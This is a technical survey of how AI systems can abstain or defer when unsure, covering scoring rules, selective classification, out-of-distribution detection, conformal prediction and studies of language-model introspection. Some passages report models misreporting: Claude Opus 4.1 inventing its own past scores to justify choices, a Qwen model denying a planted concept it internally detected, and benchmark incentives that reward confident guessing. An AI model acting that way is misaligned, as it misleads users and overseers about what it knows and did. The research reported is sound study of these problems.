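Marking a model's answers right or wrong supplies the missing false examples. But the marks must then be combined into a score, and most scoring methods encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. Several used language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as right.

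A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining earns zero, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$. This is positive only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. A confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of three points, and a threshold of 90% requires nine. The table applies several penalties to the system that got 800 of 1,000 questions right and flagged 230 answers as doubtful.

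| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it withholds flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 720 |
| 1 | 600 | 670 |
| 3 | 200 | 570 |
| 9 | −1,000 | 270 |

The penalty rewards a system for using its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but doesn't give it that ability. The system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer would answer all 1,000 questions at a penalty of three and none at a penalty of nine.

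Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. Whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so it can't work out the best policy when the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty lets one model do well across different penalties, by guessing when there is none and abstaining when it is high. They want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because developers give little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

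They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have rejected it. With open rubrics it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When wrong answers cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

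All four models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of three means that a model got more than a quarter of the questions it attempted wrong, even though each question included the scoring rule.

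## Recognising inputs one has not learned to handle

If a system knew how likely each of its answers was to be right, it could use simple arithmetic to decide when to abstain. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Let an error incur a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $\alpha$. If the system's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the system should answer only when $1-p$ is below $\alpha$. This rule picks the option with the lower expected loss on every input, so no other policy has a lower average loss. Open rubrics apply the same rule in other units, and a penalty of three points for a wrong answer corresponds to $\alpha=1/4$.

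The system that flagged 230 of its 1,000 answers was right on 93.5% of the unflagged ones and 34.8% of the flagged ones. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should withhold only the flagged answers. The total harm is then equivalent to 73 errors, compared with 200 if it answers everything. If an abstention is a twentieth as bad as an error, it should withhold all 1,000 answers, because even the unflagged ones are wrong 6.5% of the time, which is more than one in twenty.

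Chow's rule requires the true probabilities. A system can estimate them from its past results, but the estimates may be badly wrong for new kinds of input. Learning theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that hold even when the true probabilities are unknown.

### Answering only when certain

The strictest demand is that the system never gives a wrong answer. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied this in 1988 as "reliable learning". Their learner is trained on correctly labelled examples, after which it must rarely abstain and every answer it gives must be right. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, cite a proof by Jyrki Kivinen that even learning rectangles in this way can take exponentially many examples.

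In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a framework for learning called "knows what it knows". Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", after which it is given the right answer. It may reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on how complicated the problem is.

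In some problems, a system can tell exactly which inputs it has not yet learned to handle. Suppose it must work out bills in a café that sells only coffee and tea, without being told the prices. The first order is two coffees and one tea. The system replies "I don't know" and learns that the bill is $8. If the next order is four coffees and two teas, it can answer $16 with certainty, although it still doesn't know either price. It has to abstain again on an order of one coffee and one tea, and it learns that the bill is $5. Coffee must therefore cost $3 and tea $2, so it can answer every later order. With $n$ items on the menu, it abstains at most $n$ times.

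*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a general method for yes-or-no questions when the true rule is on a known finite list. The system keeps every rule that fits the correct answers seen so far. It answers if all the remaining rules agree and abstains if they don't. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so with a list of $N$ rules the system abstains at most $N-1$ times.

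For some lists of possible rules, a system that answers only when certain may have to abstain once for every rule but one. Suppose exactly one code of $n$ binary digits opens a lock, and the system has to judge whether each code it receives is the right one. There are $2^n$ codes, and so $2^n$ possible rules. If the system receives every wrong code in turn and is told the answer after each, it abstains every time, because each new code could still be the right one. It therefore abstains $2^n-1$ times, which for 20 digits is 1,048,575 times. A system that answers "no" until it is corrected makes no mistakes on the same codes, and would make only one if the right code came up. With 20 digits and all codes equally likely to be right, "no" has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on the first code, but the system that must be certain still abstains.

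Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. In a method by Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum, the system compares the predictions of all the rules not yet eliminated. With about a million rules and one permitted mistake, it gives the majority's answer if at most 1,024 rules predict otherwise, and abstains if more do. Every abstention then eliminates at least 1,024 rules, so there are at most 1,024 abstentions before the first mistake. The mistake leaves at most 1,024 rules, and the strict method then needs fewer than 1,024 further abstentions. In the lock example, this system never abstains.

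Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener applied the rule of unanimous agreement in 2010 to inputs drawn at random from a fixed source. Their selective classifier learns from $m$ examples and then answers only where all the surviving rules agree. It makes no errors if the true rule is on the list. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its chance of abstaining on a new input is at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(N\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

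With 100 rules and 10,000 examples, it abstains on fewer than 0.8% of inputs, with 99% probability.

No classifier that is certain to make no errors can answer more often than one that answers only when all the rules that fit the examples agree. Suppose another classifier answers "yes" on an input where those rules disagree. One of them gives "no" there, and since it fits all the examples, it could be the true rule. If it were, the classifier would still have seen the same examples and answered "yes", which would be wrong.

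The guarantee on abstentions can disappear when the list of rules is infinite. Balsubramani describes a case in which the rules are straight lines that separate positive points on one arc from negative points on another. If the two arcs bulge gently towards each other, one can always draw a line that fits every example so far but puts a given new point on the wrong side. The lines that fit the examples therefore disagree about every new point, and the classifier abstains on all of them. An ordinary learner would soon find a line that is almost always right.

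Certainty also depends on the true rule being on the list of candidates. If it isn't, all the rules that fit the training data can agree on a wrong answer. A longer list is more likely to include the true rule, but it also leaves more rules that can disagree. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so a system that required agreement among all the networks that fit the training data would abstain on nearly every new input.

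### Telling new inputs from familiar ones

A system could instead try to recognise inputs unlike those it learned from, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from familiar inputs but must then tell familiar from new ones in a mixture of both. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when enough familiar examples can bring a detector's error rate arbitrarily close to the best possible.

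An AI system cannot always recognise inputs it has not learned to handle if they overlap with the inputs it has learned to handle. Suppose a hospital uses a detector to flag unfamiliar scans. The detector has learned from scans of adults and now also receives scans of children. Scans with a certain appearance make up 20% of the adult scans and 50% of the children's, and all the others are easy to tell apart. The detector must treat scans with this appearance as either familiar or new, and the better choice depends on what proportion of the hospital's scans are of children.

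| Share of children | Errors if treated as familiar | Errors if treated as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

The training data contain only scans of adults, so they are the same in both situations. Any choice the detector makes will be far from the best possible in one of the two, and adding more scans of adults doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a detector $h$ on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on new ones, and $\pi$ the share of new inputs. For every $\pi$ below 1, the detectors under consideration must satisfy

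$$\min_h\big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Where no best detector exists, the minimum means the lowest value that detectors can approach. In the example, one detector makes no errors on adults and another makes none on children, so the right side is zero. With equal numbers of adults and children, the left side is 10%. Since some sources of inputs always overlap in this way, no detector can succeed for every source. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for detectors that only have to rank inputs by how familiar they seem. Complete overlap is a blind spot because the new inputs look exactly like familiar ones.

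A second theorem shows that even when familiar and new inputs never overlap, detection is still impossible in general if the possible detectors have a finite VC dimension and some of them accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. The theorem also assumes that for every input, at least one of the detectors would flag it as new. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is, as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for success.

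When familiar and new inputs do not overlap, detection with standard neural networks is possible exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, so finiteness alone guarantees little in practice. Fang and colleagues also find more useful cases, including one in which familiar data can come from only finitely many sources. Detection is then possible exactly when each source has a single detector that is nearly the best both on its familiar inputs and on every kind of new input that may come with them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

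*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) begins with a stronger negative result. Suppose the inputs are numbers and a detector has seen a thousand familiar ones between 0 and 1. The familiar inputs may fill the whole interval, or they may be a billion scattered numbers with new inputs in the gaps between them. The detector should accept a number from one of these gaps in the first case and reject it in the second, but it can't tell from a thousand examples which case it is in. If 10% of the inputs are new, no method can guarantee an average error rate below 9% for every input source of this kind, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate from accepting everything.

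The results improve if the detector can rely on some structure in the data. Suppose new inputs always lie farther than a known distance from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of an example it has seen. It never accepts a new input, and rejects fewer familiar ones as it sees more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, a single limit on the number of examples needed holds for every source. In the weaker kind, the learner eventually stops with a good detector, but no limit set in advance covers all sources.

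| What is known about the inputs | Weaker success | Stronger success |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are also a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs span a limited, known range |
| They don't overlap, and one kind is spread smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar inputs span a limited, known range |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No | No |
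| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes | No |

The last two rows apply to inputs with two or more dimensions. If the distribution of familiar inputs has no density, nearly all of them could lie on the edge of a disc. A detector that accepts only inputs between the examples it has seen would then reject most of the edge, however many examples it had.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work reasonably well because real data have such structure. But familiar examples can't reveal how close new inputs will come to them, so someone has to learn that distance from another source. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not find the limits of a system's competence. For example, a program that learned addition from numbers below 1,000 may add larger ones correctly, and a medical system can fail on a kind of scan it has seen many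 times.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs in the new setting

Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner the test inputs before it chooses where to abstain. It gets $n$ labelled examples from the old setting and $n$ unlabelled inputs from the new one, which may differ from the old in any way. They assume that the true rule is the same in both settings and is one of the rules the learner considers. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps.

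1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with $h$ on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which it disagrees with $h$, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop, and use $h$ to answer the remaining inputs.

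The algorithm stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, because each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. When it stops, the remaining inputs that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. If they made up more, step 2 would have found a suitable rule and the algorithm would have continued, because the true rule agrees with $h$ on every labelled example and disagrees with it on those inputs. The algorithm never needs to learn which rule is true.

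Rejectron also rarely rejects ordinary inputs. It never rejects a labelled example, and further inputs from the old setting resemble those examples, so a standard argument limits how many of them it rejects. For rules with VC dimension $d$, both limits hold with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ when

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

A linear rule based on nine measurements has VC dimension 10. Given 100,000 examples of each kind, there is a 99% probability that $h$ gives wrong answers on at most about 6% of the new inputs and that Rejectron rejects at most about 6% of ordinary ones. If an adversary replaces a tenth of the ordinary inputs, Rejectron rejects at most about 16% of inputs in total. These bounds hold even if the adversary knows the algorithm, the labelled examples and $h$.

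This guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because the 6% is a share of all the new inputs, including those that Rejectron rejects. If the new setting is so different that Rejectron answers only a tenth of the inputs, up to 60% of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

No method could offer this protection without seeing the new inputs. Suppose a spammer finds one forbidden image that a filter accepts, and sends it a million times. Each copy looks ordinary alone, so a filter that chose in advance where to abstain will accept them all. In a batch, the copies form a dense cluster where there were few or no training examples. Some rule that fits the training data will label the whole cluster differently from the filter, and Rejectron will reject it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a group of unusual lung scans could reveal a new disease in the same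 way, and that finding such a group is useful even after the system has answered.

One experiment tested a simple version of a related algorithm on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. When the new inputs included capitals, the letters the algorithm rejected were mostly capitals, and it was very accurate on the letters it accepted. It also did well when an adversary repeated images that the classifier got wrong.

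Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed cost $\alpha$ for an abstention. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the labelled examples and chooses its abstentions to make the worst possible total cost as low as it can. The average cost per input is then at most

$$\alpha\,\Delta+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the two settings differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no inputs. If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error and the settings differ by 10%, the learner in the last example pays at most about 1.4% of the cost of an error per input. Someone who knew exactly how the settings differed could still have to pay 1% for abstaining on the inputs that don't match.

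Rejectron is hard to use with modern systems. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, note that it handles only yes-or-no labels and must train on a data set whose size grows with the square of the number of examples. Their most serious objection is that it does not control overfitting. A very flexible model can agree with $h$ on all the training data and disagree with it almost everywhere else, which would make Rejectron reject nearly everything.

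The same idea can be used for an easier task, deciding whether a whole batch of inputs differs from the training data in a way that may harm accuracy. One test trains additional models to agree with the original on its training data and disagree with it on the new batch, and trains others to disagree with it on a fresh batch from the old setting. If disagreement is much easier to achieve on the new batch, the original model probably can't be trusted there. This test outperformed earlier ones, even with as few as ten new inputs. But it warns about the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which answers to withhold.

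### A 90% guarantee that can fail on every case of one kind

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets any model, however poor, output a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer here because "coverage" can also mean the share of inputs that a system answers.

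Suppose a trained model gives every possible answer a score for how badly it fits the question. Someone collects 99 further questions with known answers and records the score of each right answer. For a new question, the system outputs every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when all 100 scores are sorted from lowest to highest (ignoring ties). There is therefore a 90% chance that it ranks in the first 90 and the output includes the right answer.

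A system could answer when one of these sets has only one member and defer otherwise, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. If 500 of 1,000 sets have one member and all 100 permitted misses fall among them, the selective risk is 20%.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. A hit rate of 90% overall can mean 100% on nine tenths of the questions and 0% on the remaining tenth. If that tenth concerns patients with one rare condition, the system is wrong about all of them. A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people exactly like herself.

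Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give this guarantee for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Their proofs apply to inputs that vary so finely that they never repeat exactly.

1. Take any input $x$ and any possible answer $y$. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in a tiny region around $x$, where the right answer is always $y$.
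2. Make the region so small that a random input falls in it once in a million times. If the system learns from 1,000 examples, there is at most a 0.1% chance that any of them comes from the region. Otherwise its data are the same in both worlds.
3. In the second world, the guarantee requires the set for an input in the region to contain $y$ at least 90% of the time.
4. Since the system can hardly ever tell the worlds apart, its set must also contain $y$ at least 89.9% of the time in the real world.

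The same holds for every other possible answer. Shrinking the region further can bring the 89.9% arbitrarily close to 90%. The sets must therefore nearly always contain almost every possible answer, even for easy questions. A system could satisfy the guarantee by listing every possible answer 90% of the time and none the rest of the time, which would give the user no information.

Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani studied a weaker requirement, a 90% hit rate in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. A crude way to meet it is to raise the overall hit rate to 99%. Even if all the misses, 1% of inputs, fall in one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. Barber and her colleagues proved that, when the answer is a number, no method can meet the requirement for all such groups with sets smaller on average than the smallest possible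 sets with a 99% overall hit rate. For groups as small as 1% of inputs, the overall hit rate has to be 99.9%, so the sets quickly become too large to be useful as the groups shrink.

Groups named in advance are much easier to protect. With 99 test questions about medieval coins, one can choose a separate cut-off for coins and guarantee a 90% hit rate for them. But someone first has to suspect that coins are a problem and collect the questions. If the mix of questions changes within a group, even the average guarantee may fail, because the new question no longer comes from the same source as the test questions.

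### When an adversary adds some of the inputs

A system in use often has to answer each input before it sees the next, so it can't inspect a batch first as Rejectron does. In 2023 Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Abhishek Shetty introduced a model of this situation. Each input is either drawn at random from a fixed source or inserted by an adversary, and the learner is never told which. It is penalised for abstaining on a randomly drawn input but not on an inserted one. After each round it sees the right answer.

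Learning is much easier when some inputs are random than when an adversary chooses every input, because the learner can use the random inputs to find out what ordinary inputs look like. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) notes that in the fully adversarial case, even a learner that is allowed to abstain can't learn something as simple as an interval on a line.

Knowing the source of the ordinary inputs in advance helps a lot. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this knowledge, the number of mistakes over $T$ rounds needs to grow only in proportion to $d\log T$, where $d$ is again the VC dimension. If the source is unknown, there are rules with VC dimension 1 for which every learner makes at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ mistakes or $\sqrt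 T$ needless abstentions ($\sqrt T$ is 1,000 over a million rounds).

Researchers closed the gap to this minimum within the year. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first general method for an unknown source. When the two kinds of error are balanced, both grow roughly like $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 over a million rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to about $\sqrt{dT}$, which matches the minimum. Both results assume that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the guarantees cover only some sets of rules.

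These methods also assume that one of the rules the learner considers is right about every input. Montasser drops this assumption and lets the adversary choose the labels too. The learner then tries not to make many more mistakes than the best single rule would have made. The method uses pairs of rules called brackets. For example, suppose students pass an exam if their score is above an unknown mark. A bracket might put the mark between 52 and 54. It predicts a fail below 52 and a pass above 54, and abstains in between. If the best rule's pass mark is in that range, the bracket only makes mistakes that the best rule also makes.

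1. Divide the rounds into blocks, and abstain throughout the first.
2. Before each later block, construct enough brackets that every possible rule lies inside one of them. Make each so narrow that no earlier input falls in its gap.
3. In each round, pick a bracket at random, giving more weight to those with fewer mistakes in the current block, and follow it.

The learner doesn't have to work out which earlier inputs the adversary inserted. If no earlier input falls in a gap, no earlier ordinary input does either, so future ordinary inputs will rarely fall there. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gaps. For rules such as linear classifiers, the excess mistakes and the needless abstentions can both grow like $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring factors that depend on the rules and grow slowly with $T$. If one rule is right about every input, both can grow like $\sqrt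 T$. This holds even against an adversary who reacts to the learner.

Computing time is still a serious obstacle. For linear rules with $d$ measurements, the number of brackets can grow as the number of past inputs raised to a power proportional to $d$. Montasser leaves open whether faster methods exist, and whether similar guarantees against adversaries that react are possible for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension.

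Montasser also analyses a version in which the learner sees the right answer only when it doesn't abstain, and the guarantees are almost the same. This version suits a content filter that receives complaints about its errors but no feedback on whether the messages it withheld were harmless. When someone answers the questions on which a system abstains, as in "knows what it knows" learning, the system's guarantees depend on how often it may ask for help. The theory doesn't count abstentions on inserted inputs against the learner, but if a person has to deal with every abstention, an adversary who can't cause many errors can still take up that person's time.

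## What language models can tell about themselves

The learners in the previous results discover where they fail from labelled examples and corrections, and anyone else with the same examples could discover it too. A language model might have another source of evidence, because its answers come from calculations that its text doesn't show. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people don't share. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing that you are hungry without watching how you behave.

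A machine has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Researchers can test for this by asking a model to predict what it will do in some situation, then asking a second model with the same evidence about the first one's behaviour to make the same prediction. If the first model does reliably better, and the second is at least as capable, the first is probably using information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If they do equally well, the first model's predictions may still be accurate and useful, but an outside observer could have made them too.

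People have less of this access than they tend to think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, yet none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a measurement problem identified in later research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Confidence can rise and fall with accuracy without any self-monitoring, because the same evidence can produce both the answer and the confidence.

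### Predicting oneself better than others can

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be simulating its own answer internally and using the result as its prediction. That would be privileged access, but a model can predict its answer this way without knowing whether the answer is right.

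In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own knowledge of grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so one can check whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here", and then ask it which sentence is grammatical. The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

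Even a correct self-report may rest on evidence available to anyone. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was. It was judging by the text it had written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models', and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

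### Detecting a planted concept

An experimenter can also change a model's internal state directly, so that the model can't work out the answer from the text alone. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers its network calculates on the way to each word) after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

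Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, at the best injection strength and network layer. A trial counted only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own text. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

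In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intended. The model apparently checked its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word, so altering that state made its report false.

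Singh and colleagues doubt that these reports are specifically about activations. In Lindsey's main design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that described the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, two openly available models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

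Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models learn from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the initial representation of the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When the labels were changed so that they no longer depended on the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Success at the original task is therefore not evidence of privileged access.

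*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects planted concepts to two groups of features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can strengthen or suppress. One group makes the model answer "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, which allows the model to report a planted concept. Gemma's base version, trained only to continue text, lacks this mechanism and reported a planted concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

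The developers of another model, OLMo, published copies of it from each stage of its training. Its ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart appeared at the stage where they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the experimenters suppressed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

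Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anyone had planted a concept earlier in the conversation, but its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one, which weakened in the final layers. A document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any additional false alarms. The model also had some information about which of nine concepts had been planted, though it often couldn't tell which one it was. It recovered about 1 bit of the 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification.

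*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise asked models where in a text the disturbance had occurred, and identified internal components that affect which position the models report. Locating a disturbance takes more than a general sense that something is wrong. But Singh and colleagues argue that even accurate reports would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some size would also be accurate, without having any representation of its own states.

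For a system that has to defer, this philosophical question matters less than whether the alarm goes off at the right times. An alarm that gives no reason would be useful if it also went off when the model was about to answer incorrectly. These experiments don't test that, because they disturb the model artificially, and ordinary ignorance involves no such disturbance.

### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

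*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes a mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar people and things. Features that lead to the reply "I can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question, but "known entity" features suppress them when the subject is familiar. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name activates the known entity features. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated these features for Batkin, the model stated that he plays chess.

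The mechanism can fail without any interference, because a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the fact in question. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The model recognised his name, which suppressed the default refusal, but it apparently couldn't recall one of his papers. Once the refusal is suppressed, the model has to produce some title, and the most plausible one looks like any correct answer.

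People make a similar mistake. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which says that people may judge their own memory by cues such as familiarity, without consulting the memory itself. In both cases the self-assessment uses a real internal signal, but the signal measures the wrong thing.

### Two games that don't ask for confidence

Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about self-doubt and can imitate it, so their statements about themselves are weak evidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts a method from animal research. Because a monkey can't report how sure it is, psychologists let it skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would have failed.

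In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a fictional teammate, and it has to get the team as many right answers as possible. It first sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers, usually without being told which were right, and a record of which ones the teammate got right. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions, so he could check whether it kept the ones it could answer. He used 447 difficult science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, with 17 models or model settings from six companies.

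A model could do well here by recognising questions that are hard for everyone. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly a model's decisions were related to its earlier success after controlling for topic, answer type, question length and similar cues. For some models he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation, which is 0 if no relation remains and 1 if the remaining relation is perfect.

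In many models, earlier success correlated with decisions more strongly than chance is likely to explain, but the largest correlation was only 0.3. At that level, earlier success accounts for about 9% of the variation in decisions that the cues leave unexplained. Few models showed the correlation on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

A model can be confident and wrong, so its success on a question is an imperfect measure of the uncertainty it could have detected. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions to delegate with how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers when it was tested alone. The correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Internal uncertainty thus influenced whether a model delegated, although the cues of difficulty often had at least as much influence. Some of these cues were misleading. For example, several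 models delegated questions that asked for a number more often, even though they were better than average at those.

Nearly all models sensibly delegated more to a teammate with a better record. But OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its decisions, it sometimes invented its own score on the earlier questions. In one explanation it said it had got 22% right and so delegated, and in others it said it had got 64% right and so answered.

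The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. To comply, it has to work out what it would say and then avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told that its first response had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% in the game, the increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. That proportion, one half, is about the best any model managed.

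A model might also change its answers by guessing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked each of these explanations on the multiple-choice questions.

- Random guessing would give chance-level accuracy on questions the model had first got wrong. The models that changed their answers more often did better than that.
- A model that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice. Most models did favour it.
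- Added noise would spread the model's probabilities more widely than before. This happened with several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of questions. The models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, which is still puzzling because a model should be best able to avoid an answer it is sure of.

The games are good evidence that models use internal signals, because the models' decisions depended less on surface cues than their directly stated confidence did. But the games don't establish privileged access by the usual test, because no second model tried to predict the same decisions from the same evidence. Ackerman also can't fully rule out that developers had taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at.

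### Predicting success on real tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models became less overconfident from one generation to the next.

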